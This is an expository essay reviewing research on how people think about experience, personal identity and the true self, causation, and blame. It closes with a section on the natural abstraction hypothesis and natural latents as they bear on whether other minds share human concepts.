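Most people think it would be terrible to hurt newborn babies, even though newborns have no beliefs about where people keep things. Explaining this concern for their welfare requires a different variable, experience, which includes pain, pleasure, hunger and fear.

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published an online survey of how people think about different kinds of minds. More than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, an adult, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. Two dimensions, experience and agency, explained most of the differences between the characters. Experience covered capacities such as hunger, pain and joy, and agency covered capacities such as planning, memory and self-control. People thought that the baby had a lot of experience but little agency, and that God had the reverse.

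The survey also asked which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, and which would deserve more punishment for causing a death. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its perceived experience but only 0.26 with its perceived agency. Punishment correlated at 0.22 with experience and 0.82 with agency. These figures are rough because they come from averages for only 13 characters. They also don't establish that seeing experience in something causes concern for it, since people might attribute more feelings to animals they already love.

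Which capacities go together may depend on which ones researchers ask about. Gray and colleagues' dimension of experience included both pain and embarrassment. Kara Weisman and colleagues later asked American adults about a wider range of capacities and found three groups: bodily sensations, social emotions, and perception and thought.

In 2021, Weisman and colleagues compared 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked simple questions about people, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. In all five countries, both children and adults separated bodily sensations from thinking. Some groups placed social emotions such as love and pride with the body, some with the mind, and some in a category of their own. An outsider could therefore expect people in all five countries to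 recognise hunger and pain as a distinct part of mental life, but would be taking more of a risk in assuming that they all think of humiliation as the same kind of thing as pain.

More of people's values concern pain and pleasure than belief, because people usually care about pain and pleasure for their own sake. A headache is bad for the person who has it even if it changes nothing else in her life. Many false beliefs are bad only because of what they lead to. If Maxi looks in the cupboard and then finds the chocolate in the drawer, his mistake has only delayed him by a few seconds. But a man may want to know whether his friend really likes him even if the truth would make him unhappy.

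People also care about what someone feels, not only the signs of it. If a hospital gave a patient a drug that stopped her moving during surgery and another that erased her memory of it, but no painkiller, she would show hardly any evidence of pain. Almost anyone would still want her to have the painkiller.

There is little evidence about when children begin to posit this variable, despite its importance. Newborns often cry when they hear other newborns crying, but the noise may simply upset them. In *Dangerous Ground*, infants aged 12 to 15 months watched an animated character jump over trenches to reach its goals. They expected it to prefer shallower trenches, and they inferred that it valued a goal more if it had risked a deeper trench to reach it. The infants might have thought that a fall would cause the character pain, or only that it would stop or damage it.

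A 2009 study by Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello comes closer. Toddlers of 18 and 25 months watched one adult take or destroy another's belongings, such as by tearing up her picture. The victim showed no emotion, but toddlers looked more concerned for her, and were more likely to help her afterwards, than when the other adult did something similar but harmless. They seem to have inferred a feeling she did not show. But that feeling was distress about a loss, and toddlers might have helped because they thought the other adult had treated her badly.

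To test for pain in the same way, researchers could let toddlers touch a prickly brush with a bare hand and then with a padded glove. The toddlers would then watch two people with equally blank faces press a hand against the brush, one with a bare hand and the other wearing the glove. If the toddlers were more concerned for the person with the bare hand, they would be responding to pain that neither person had expressed.

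## The true self and personal identity

People suppose that the beliefs and feelings they attribute to someone belong to a person who lasts through many changes. A woman may say that her husband isn't the man she married, yet she doesn't think she has been married to two men. Her remark makes sense because "the same person" can refer to three different things:

- identity: whether he is one and the same individual as before (identical twins, however alike, are two individuals);
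- similarity: how much he has changed;
- the true self: what he is deep down, whatever he is like on the surface.

Whether someone is the same individual, how much he has changed, and whether he is being his true self are separate questions. If a man stops drinking after twenty years, his wife may think he is the same individual, has changed a great deal, and is finally being himself.

### The duplicated hamster

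Children seem to think that some parts of an individual are harder to copy than others. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed 5- and 6-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the copy had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. They expected events stored in a digital camera to survive copying better than the hamster's memories did, so they did not simply think that a machine can't copy records of the past. When the original hamster had a name, they thought even fewer of its memories had been copied.

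These children apparently posited something in the hamster that does not automatically come with its body. But the questions were about what the copy would remember, so they don't show whether a child would mind taking the copy home instead of the original.

### Conscience and memory

Many philosophers since John Locke have held that memory makes someone the same person over time. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, tested whether ordinary people agree. They told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Participants then rated whether the patient was "still Jim", from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if Jim was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he lost either his memories of his own life or his desires, and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience.

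Two larger experiments used long lists of traits. In one, 209 people judged how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In the other, 318 people judged which of a man's traits would follow his soul into a new body.

| Kind of trait | Change to the person if a pill removed it | Agreement that it would move with the soul (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 4.7 |
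| Other personality traits | 52% | not tested |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 4.1 |
| Memories | 39% | 4.2 |
| Perception | 38% | 2.4 |

Some memories mattered much more than others. Participants judged that forgetting how to ride a bike changed a person by only 20%, while losing cherished memories of time with parents changed them by 53%. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols concluded that people care most about the parts of the mind that affect relationships. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) found something similar for moral beliefs. Changes to widely shared beliefs seemed to alter a person more than changes to controversial ones, apparently because people expected them to damage relationships more.

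The experiments asked about different things, though. The question about Jim seems to be about identity, and the question about the pill was about the amount of change. Two further experiments, about reincarnation and about meeting an old friend after 40 years, asked explicitly about the true self. Moral traits ranked highest in every experiment. They may matter to identity, the amount of change and the true self, or participants may have been thinking about the true self throughout.

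### Relatives of people with dementia

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real cases by surveying 248 people, mostly spouses of patients, through online support groups for three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and self-restraint, Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Respondents reported similar difficulty with daily life for all three diseases, so general disability does not explain the difference.

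The researchers then estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. If a patient's moral traits had changed by one standard deviation more, the patient's identity seemed to have changed by 0.73 standard deviations more. The figure for language problems was 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality traits had no measurable effect.

This agrees with the answers about Jim, but the same respondents rated both the patient's morals and identity. A wife who already felt her husband had become a stranger might have judged his behaviour more harshly. The survey also had questions about the true self (whether changes were "deep" and whether the patient was the same "underneath"), but none about whether a different individual now occupied the patient's body.

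### Getting worse and getting better

In 1848, an accident drove an iron rod through the skull of a railway worker called Phineas Gage. He had been responsible and mild-mannered, but became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often used his case to argue that a large enough change seems to end one person and begin another.

In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) suspected that the direction of the change matters as well as its size. He told 140 people either that a kind Phineas became cruel or that a cruel Phineas became kind. They then rated whom they agreed with more, on a scale from 1 (Art, who thinks that one person has changed) to 7 (Bart, who thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

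Tobia found the same pattern with a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist plans to give his future estates to the peasants, and makes his wife promise to hold him to this even if he changes his mind. Years later, he asks her to release him from the plan. Participants were more inclined to say he was a different man, who could not release her from her promise, if he had lost his socialist ideals (3.63) than if he had started out against giving the land away and later come to favour it (2.85).

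All four averages were below the midpoint of 4. Even when Phineas became cruel, participants leaned towards Art's view that he was still the same person.

### One person or two?

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, objected that such studies measure similarity rather than identity. If Jim loses his conscience, he may seem like a different person, but he doesn't need a new passport and he still owes his old debts.

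De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied that similarity cannot explain Tobia's result, because becoming kind is as large a change as becoming cruel. They also argued that Gage's family meant what they said, and that passports and debts belong to legal identity, a separate matter. In their view, people think of moral goodness as a person's essence, without which that person no longer exists.

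In a rejoinder, Starmans and Bloom accepted that people may see goodness as the most important thing about someone, but denied that people think someone who loses it stops existing. People say "I'm not myself today" without meaning it literally. Becoming good may seem a smaller change than becoming bad because people think the goodness was there all along, which would explain Tobia's result without any change of identity.

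Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, looked for practical consequences. They asked 290 people to imagine that a scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and that doctors could save only one of the two patients. If both patients had lost their consciences, 23% of participants would save neither, compared with 5% if both had lost their memories. A follow-up asked 288 people which patient to care for at home and found no such difference between the two losses. Even the first result is weak evidence about identity, because a man may feel that he owes less to a brother who has turned cruel without doubting that he is still his brother.

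A more direct test is to ask participants how many people a story describes. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues gave new participants slightly altered versions of the stories about Phineas and Jim. They repeated the original questions and also asked for this count, excluding minor characters such as the doctors.

| Story | Rating (1 = same person, 7 = not the same) | Participants who counted one person |
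|---|---|---|
| Phineas becomes kind | 2.65 | 93% |
| Phineas becomes cruel | 3.32 | 92% |
| Jim is unchanged | 1.93 | 86% |
| Jim has no memories | 2.73 | 91% |
| Jim has no conscience | 3.22 | 93% |

The ratings followed much the same pattern as in the original studies, but the counts hardly varied. Participants also agreed strongly that the man who was cruel after the accident had once been kind, which would be false if he were someone new. Starmans and Bloom therefore seem to be right about identity. Their claim that the original questions measured only similarity is less secure, since similarity alone does not explain why getting worse matters more than getting better. The true self could explain it, though Schwenkler and colleagues note that their data do not show which explanation is right.

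### Good deep down

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked participants directly whether a change in someone's behaviour came from the person's true self or from a "surface self" learned from others. In one example, a man called Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or he changed in the opposite direction. Participants attributed changes for the better to the true self more often than changes for the worse.

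*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated this study with 803 Americans. The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in answers that the type of change explains after other factors in the analysis are set aside. It was 0.39 in the original study and 0.20 in the replication. The original probably overestimated the effect, but 0.20 is still substantial.

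In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found that misanthropic Americans were more likely to predict that a reformed character would go back to his old ways. Yet even the most misanthropic participants thought that good behaviour was truer to a person's deepest self than bad behaviour (5.9 against 4.1 on a 9-point scale).

The same researchers found the effect in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, although Americans described themselves in more individualistic terms than the others. The participants outside the United States came from universities, and 68 of the 170 Singaporeans failed an attention check. Strohminger accepts in her reply to critics, *Nina Strohminger’s response*, that rural populations might differ, and claims only that the belief appears in several cultures.

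Tibetan Buddhists are a harder test because their religion denies that there is a self. *The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman) reports that they still consider moral features more central to a person's essence than any other psychological trait, as do Hindus in India. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues expected people who did not believe in a lasting self to fear losing it less. Tibetan monks denied the continuity of the self more strongly than the other groups, but they reported the greatest fear of death. This may be because monks spend more time thinking about death, but the result suggests that people can sincerely reject a hidden variable, here the lasting self, and still care about it.

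There is less evidence on whether people value the true self for its own sake. In a 2008 study by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, people were reluctant to take drugs that would make them kinder or more empathetic, but more willing to take drugs for memory or concentration. They may have wanted to stay who they were, or thought they were already kind enough. A better test would describe two men who treated their wives equally well all their lives, one out of love and the other only out of fear of gossip. If people thought the first man's wife had the better marriage, they would be valuing something in him that made no difference to how he behaved.

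### Whose idea of good?

People disagree about what is good, and their beliefs about other people's true selves differ accordingly. Newman, Bloom and Knobe described a man who felt attracted to other men but believed homosexuality was wrong. Liberals were more likely to see the attraction as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief as part of it.

Some philosophers identify the true self with a person's immediate desires, and others with the desires the person wants to have. Neither theory fits these answers, because the part of the man that participants chose as his true self depended on their own politics.

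This effect of observers' values was small in the original study (0.04) but much larger in Lee and Feldman's replication (0.35). Participants in the replication stated their politics before reading the stories. One reviewer noted that stating their politics first might have encouraged participants to give answers that matched them, but thought the effects too solid for it to matter much (reviews published with Chambers, 2025, *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*).

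People's moral views also influence what they think someone else values and whether they think he is happy or weak-willed. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) examined earlier findings of this effect in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*. Suppose a hired killer decides to give up killing, then gives in to greed and takes another job. Most people would call this weakness of will. They are less likely to say so if he decides to carry on killing, then gives in to the feeling that it is wrong. He goes against his own decision in both cases, but people tend to think that the feeling comes from his true self and the greed does not.

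People who care less about morality may also see it as less central to the self. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits gave less extra weight to moral information when judging identity, and sometimes gave it no extra weight.

### What someone really wants

These findings create a problem for anyone who tries to respect what another person really wants. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes the philosopher Joshua Knobe on Mark Pierpont, a follower of the ex-gay movement, whose members try to overcome homosexual desires. Knobe argues that people's conclusions about Pierpont's true self will depend on whether they think a gay life is valuable.

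Suppose two friends of a man like Pierpont agree about how strong his desires are, how long he has had them and what he says about them. One thinks there is a 90% chance that he really wants a relationship with a man, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. If both try to do what he really wants, one will introduce him to somebody and the other will encourage him to keep resisting. Asking them to put their own values aside won't help, because each believes they already have. More facts about him may not help either, whereas a missing engraving should make any owner more suspicious that her ring was swapped, whatever she values.

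The reasoning is therefore partly circular. If we define what is good for someone as what his true self wants, but identify his true self by asking which of his wishes are good, we end up with the values we started from. So the true self cannot serve as a neutral basis for deciding what to value, unlike an object's history or a person's pain, which observers can at least try to establish without first deciding what is good.

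The circularity is only partial because observers choose among wishes the person actually has. They will also accept that someone has a bad true self if a story says so explicitly. Strohminger concludes that the true self is "radically subjective" and so not a scientific concept, but allows that a person's own view of it might reflect something coherent, such as personal values. The man would still be using values to decide which of his wishes are truly his, but they would be his own rather than his friends'.

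The problem has practical consequences in medicine. Suppose a woman who prizes her independence signs an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she develops dementia. Years later, she has dementia, seems content and says she wants to live. Her son might say his real mother is the one who signed, while a nurse might say the contented woman's wishes should count. Tobia's results suggest the son will find it easier to think of his mother as gone if he sees her dementia as a change for the worse. He may present this judgment as a fact about who she is, though it depends partly on how much he values independence.

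It would help to replace "What does she really want?" with narrower questions, such as which wish is stronger, which she would keep if she could choose, and what she would say if she understood her situation. The answers depend on her, not on whoever is asking. But they may conflict, and deciding which to follow takes a value judgment that her son and the nurse would have to make openly.

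## Causes and responsibility for outcomes

A woman comes home to find her vase in pieces on the floor. Her son may have knocked it over, or the wind may have blown it off the sill. The pieces could lie in the same places either way, but she cares what made the vase fall, and she will be angry with her son only if he did it.

*Causal events enter awareness faster than non-causal events* recounts how the philosopher David Hume argued that our senses never detect causation, and Immanuel Kant held that our minds bring the concept to the world. If they were right, even someone who watches a vase fall has to infer the cause, which makes it a latent variable.

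### Seeing one thing move another

In the 1940s, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte argued that people perceive causes much as they perceive shapes. In his best-known display, a black square slides towards a stationary red one and stops when they touch, and the red square immediately moves off at the same speed. People report that the black square made the red one move, which Michotte called the launching effect. According to *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*, the impression disappears if there is a pause before the red square moves or a gap between the squares.

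The impression that the black square moves the red one goes beyond the motion on the screen, and it isn't accurate physics. White (2025), in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, points out that colliding objects exert equal and opposite forces. The red square therefore stops the black one as much as the black one moves the red, but nobody reports seeing the red square act on the black one.

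Michotte often tested only himself and two colleagues, and he used no statistics. White therefore ran 14 preregistered experiments based on Michotte's, with 100 students. Some of Michotte's findings replicated, but others replicated only partly or not at all, and a pause had different effects from those he had reported. The launching effect itself is well established, because many other laboratories have found it.

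In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed one group of 6-month-olds a launch, in which one object hits another and sets it moving, until they lost interest. Another group watched the same movements with a pause before the second object moved. Both groups then saw their display in reverse. The direction of motion changed for everyone, but the objects switched roles as pusher and pushed only in the launch. Infants who had seen the launch regained more interest. *Detecting Launching*, a set of lecture notes on the study, explains this logic but questions whether the result shows that infants perceive causes, since they may only have told two kinds of sequence apart. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, are more confident and credit 6-month-olds with a rich understanding of launches.

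### Removing the cause and running the scene again

A collision can look causal without changing the outcome. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. If B was heading for the gate anyway, most people would hesitate to say that A caused B to go through.

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, propose that people answer such questions by imagining the scene without A. Their model uses the same kind of physics engine as the one for block towers:

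1. Note what actually happened, such as B going through the gate.
2. Remove A and run the scene again.
3. From the moment when A would have hit B, shift B's direction slightly at random at every step, because people can't be sure where B would have gone.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the outcome changes.

In symbols, the degree to which A made a difference to whether the outcome e occurred is

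P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove A)

where S is everything that happened in the actual scene and e′ is the outcome of a rerun. If B misses the gate in 900 of the 1,000 reruns, the score is 0.9, and people should say that A caused B to go through. If B misses in only 100, the score is 0.1.

In a preliminary study, 41 people judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A, and another 41 judged how far A had caused or prevented the outcome. The two groups' average judgments correlated at 0.96. But the balls moved differently in every clip, so the second group might have relied on some visible feature of the motion.

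The next experiment ruled that out. In one pair of clips, A knocked B through the gate in the same way, but a brick stood in a different place. In one clip the brick would have blocked B's original path, and in the other B would have gone through the gate without A's help. The 82 participants gave A much more credit in the first clip, although the brick touched nothing in either. Across all 18 clips, their causal judgments had a correlation of 0.95 with their judgments of what would have happened without A. The correlation was 0.99 for participants who answered the questions about what would have happened first and 0.92 for the others. The questions may therefore have encouraged people to think this way, but they don't account for most of the effect.

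This is good evidence that a cause is something people add to what they see. A complete record of how both balls moved would not show whether A was responsible. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements, which provide a separate test of the model.

### Whether and how

Sometimes a cause makes no difference to whether something happens. Suppose ball B hits ball A, which knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. Without A, B would have hit E itself, and E would probably still have gone through. Yet people give A some of the credit.

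Gerstenberg and colleagues explain this with a second test, in which the model moves A very slightly instead of removing it. If E then goes through the gate at a different moment or in a different place, A affected how the outcome happened. In a third test, the model removes the other ball and checks whether A would have been enough by itself. This matters when two balls hit E at the same time and either could have knocked it in alone, because removing only one of them would not change whether E went through.

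In an experiment comparing these tests, 41 people rated how responsible each of two balls was for the outcome in 32 clips. The table shows how well several models matched their average ratings.

| What the model considers | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Whether the ball made a difference | 0.61 |
| Whether and how it made a difference | 0.82 |
| Whether, how, and whether it was sufficient | 0.87 |
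| Ten visible cues, such as speed and contact | 0.77 |

The full model's advantage over visible cues is smaller here than it was with the brick. The most useful of the ten cues was whether the ball had transferred force to E, which in these clips is equivalent to the test of how. The full model also predicted people's judgments poorly when A knocked E in just before B would have. Nearly everyone gave A almost full responsibility and B none, but the model predicted less for A because E would have gone in anyway.

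People disagreed most about a clip in which ball B knocked A out of the way just before A would have blocked E. Some held B highly responsible for E going through the gate, while others gave it almost no responsibility, presumably because it never touched E. The two groups may have been using the same word for two different variables, as people seem to do with the name of a rebuilt boat.

The causes a person can distinguish also depend on what else is in her model. In an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. If a model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. To single out Suzy's throw as the cause, the model also needs variables for whose stone hit the bottle. If Suzy's parents are upset that her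 stone broke the bottle, an outsider whose model lacks these variables could not represent what they are upset about.

### Lightning and oxygen

A forest fire started by lightning needs oxygen as much as lightning, yet people say the lightning caused it. People tend to single out the abnormal cause when an outcome needed all of its causes, but the more normal cause when any one of them would have been enough.

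Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, explain both tendencies with one formula. The strength of a cause C is

(1 − p) × N + p × S

Here p is how likely people are to imagine C happening when they think of ways things could have gone. N is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without C, and 0 otherwise. S is the probability that C would have brought about the outcome in a situation where neither had occurred. When C is abnormal, people mostly imagine it not happening, so its strength as a cause depends mainly on whether it was necessary for the outcome.

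Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, illustrate the problem with a game. Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. She has a 10% chance of drawing green from the first and a 40% chance of drawing blue from the second. She draws both and wins. If the rules required both colours, N is 1 for each ball. S is 0.4 for the green ball, which would have needed a blue one, and 0.1 for the blue ball. With p equal to the actual chances, the strengths are

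green: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94

blue: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

If either colour was enough, N is 0 and S is 1 for both balls, so the strengths are 0.1 for green and 0.4 for blue.

Quillien and Lucas instead think that people imagine alternatives close to what actually happened, and judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those alternatives. In their model, people keep each event as it was with probability 0.73, the value that best fitted their experiments, and otherwise redraw it. Green therefore comes up in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 76%, of the imagined games, and blue in about 84%. The table compares the two accounts for Alice's game.

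| Rule and ball | Icard and colleagues' formula | Quillien and Lucas's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed: green | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Both needed: blue | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Either enough: green | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Either enough: blue | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Both accounts rank the balls in the same order, and both fit earlier data well. Quillien and Lucas ran four experiments to distinguish between the accounts, using games and scenes with at least three possible causes. Their own account matched people's judgments better.

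Identifying lightning rather than oxygen as the cause of a fire helps people predict other fires, because oxygen is almost always present without a fire. *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) contrasts prediction with the purpose of finding something to change, which gives a larger role to what is normal.

### Norms and blame

"Normal" can mean permitted as well as common. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described a university department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Most people said that the professor had caused the problem and that the assistant had not. The formula accounts for this case if people readily imagine a rule-breaker obeying the rule.

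Two colleagues could therefore agree about everything that happened that day and still disagree about who caused the problem, if only one of them thinks the rule about pens applies to professors. As with the true self, their values would affect what they took to be a fact.

But perhaps people use "caused" to mean "was to blame for". *Following the FAD* draws on a view of this kind, that everyday claims about causes are partly claims about responsibility. This is a natural reading of the story about the pens, but it works less well for Alice's game, since nobody deserves blame for drawing a green ball. It also has difficulty explaining a new effect that *Normality and actual causal strength* predicted and then found in two studies. When either of two actions would have been enough to produce the outcome, people judged an action to be less of a cause if it was abnormal. If they had simply been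 assigning blame, breaking a rule should not have made someone seem less of a cause.

These results suggest that blame is not the whole explanation, but it may still contribute when people break rules. Blame also depends on what people knew at the time. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado say researchers often neglect to control for this knowledge.

Some causal claims are matters of fact, even though norms influence which cause people pick out. James Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that picking out "the" cause is only one kind of causal judgment. The rules about taking pens don't change whether the receptionist would have had one if the professor had left one alone. An outsider trying to learn what someone values should keep that factual question separate from the question of whom that person calls the cause.

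### Punishing outcomes and intentions

Suppose two drivers look at their phones for the same few seconds. One hits a child and the other hits nothing. Many people think that both drove equally badly, but that the first deserves a much heavier punishment.

In experiments published in 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that participants judged how wrong an act was mostly by what the person had believed and wanted. When they judged how much punishment the person deserved, they also gave weight to whether the act had caused harm.

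When real money is at stake, people punish others partly for results that depend on chance. In a game that Cushman and colleagues reported in 2009, one player divided $10 with another by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any of them could produce any result. The second player saw which die the first had chosen and could then add to or subtract from the first player's earnings. Second players took the choice of die into account, but they punished selfish results even when the first player had chosen a die that usually gave a fair or generous split.

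The players who punished accidental outcomes may have valued a fair result and taken out their disappointment on whoever was responsible. Alternatively, punishing accidents may encourage people to take more care. Hidden intentions are less likely to be the whole explanation, because the first player's choice of die made their intention fairly clear. Children care about intentions from an early age. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, 3- and 4-year-olds relied on intentions when judging who was nicer or deserved punishment, though less consistently when saying whom they liked.

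### Intentions in ten societies

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people everywhere give intentions this much weight. The researchers told stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or ate a forbidden food. He did it on purpose or by accident, or had a motive for or against doing it. Participants judged how bad the act was, whether he should be punished and what others would think of him.

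Overall, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. The ratio was about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on Yasawa, a Fijian island in a region where many people say nobody can know another's mind.

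In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) objected that the Yasawans had given nearly the same mild answers about every offence. They may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. Barrett replied that differences in how people understood the stories might explain some or all of the variation, but that the data were still worth having. The Yasawa result is therefore weak evidence that people there disregard intentions.

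Barrett himself later argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) point out that every society in the study excused some acts, such as hitting an attacker in self-defence, because of the reasons for them. Differences in how societies judged particular offences also explained about twice as much variation as differences in the weight they gave to intention overall.

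In Madagascar, how much intent matters depends on the offence. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people there expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident, which calls for an apology and repayment, and killing it on purpose, which leads to a village assembly and further penalties.

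Barrett and Saxe also discuss a survey of historical records for rules that imposed the same punishment or compensation regardless of the offender's intent. Of 38 societies with relevant records, 16 had some such rules, typically for homicide. People in these societies may still have considered intent. A family that has lost a son needs support whether or not the killer meant to do it, so compensation can depend on who caused the death even if blame depends on intent.

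### Doing harm and allowing it

People often judge someone more harshly for causing a death than for failing to prevent one. In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other goes in to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The boy dies in both cases, and both men want him to. Rachels concluded that doing harm is not in itself worse than allowing it, but many people would still say that only the first man killed his cousin.

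The test of removing the cause explains why, since the boy would have lived without the first man but would have drowned anyway without the second. To see the second man as a cause, we have to imagine him pulling the boy out rather than being absent. But we could also imagine many other people coming to rescue the boy, so we need some way to choose among them. Norms may provide one, since we expect a relative standing by the bath to help, but not a stranger in another town. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) extends the simulation model to failures to act.

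Two people can seem responsible to different degrees even when both act. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* gives the example of Mike, who knocks over a bottle, and Peter, who stops Jack from catching it. The spill would not have happened if either Mike or Peter had not acted, but most people think Mike caused it more.

Someone who cared only about final states would ignore these differences. In one well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a large man into its path. Many people in Western studies say the bystander should not push him, even though four more people would die as a result. They seem to care about not killing someone as well as about how many people die, though they might also doubt that the push would work. The weight people give to not killing may vary, since *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance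 of sacrificing one person to save several in a farming population in Nicaragua.

### Paying to do it oneself

People also care about causing good outcomes. In an experiment published in 2014, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Based on these estimates, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings in 56% of decisions, but they bet on themselves in 65%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

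For example, suppose a woman thinks she has a 60% chance of answering correctly and her partner has a 66% chance. If she bets on herself, she gives up 0.06 / 0.66, or about 9%, of what she could expect to earn. Overconfidence doesn't easily explain this choice, because the calculation uses her own estimates. However, she may have understated her own chance when she reported it.

A participant who wants her own answer to decide her payment, rather than her partner's, may value having earned the money herself, or she may just enjoy feeling in control. To separate these motives, researchers could tell participants that a computer will always report that their own answer decided the payment, even when their partner's did. A participant who would still pay to have her own answer decide it would value actually causing the outcome.

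A father may want to be the one who teaches his daughter to swim. If her uncle secretly teaches her first, she can swim just as well, but her father hasn't got what he wanted. A helper who considered only whether the girl could swim would think the uncle had done the father a favour.

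## Evidence from other animals and from neural networks

The evidence so far shows which variables people posit, but an outsider trying to help them may not posit the same ones. An alien that already divides the world into lasting objects can easily understand that a woman wants her stolen bicycle back. But if the alien represents only a changing field of colours, someone must first find something in its model that corresponds to the bicycle. How hard that is depends on whether our variables reflect the world's structure or the peculiarities of human minds.

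The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners would arrive at roughly the same summaries of the world, because the world's structure favours them. In a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth split it into three claims:

- for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it;
- the concepts people use every day are summaries of this kind;
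- a wide variety of other minds would learn and use approximately the same summaries.

For example, a gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's rotation angle. Wentworth presents the hypothesis as a claim about the world that still needs testing.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical account of which latent variables different learners can share. A latent variable Λ is natural over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

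- mediation: once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ);
- redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero.

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, measured in bits, that remains after seeing X₁.

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, with a 60% chance of heads each time. Anyone who knows this bias learns nothing about the last 500 flips from the first 500. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias, usually to within about 4 percentage points. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

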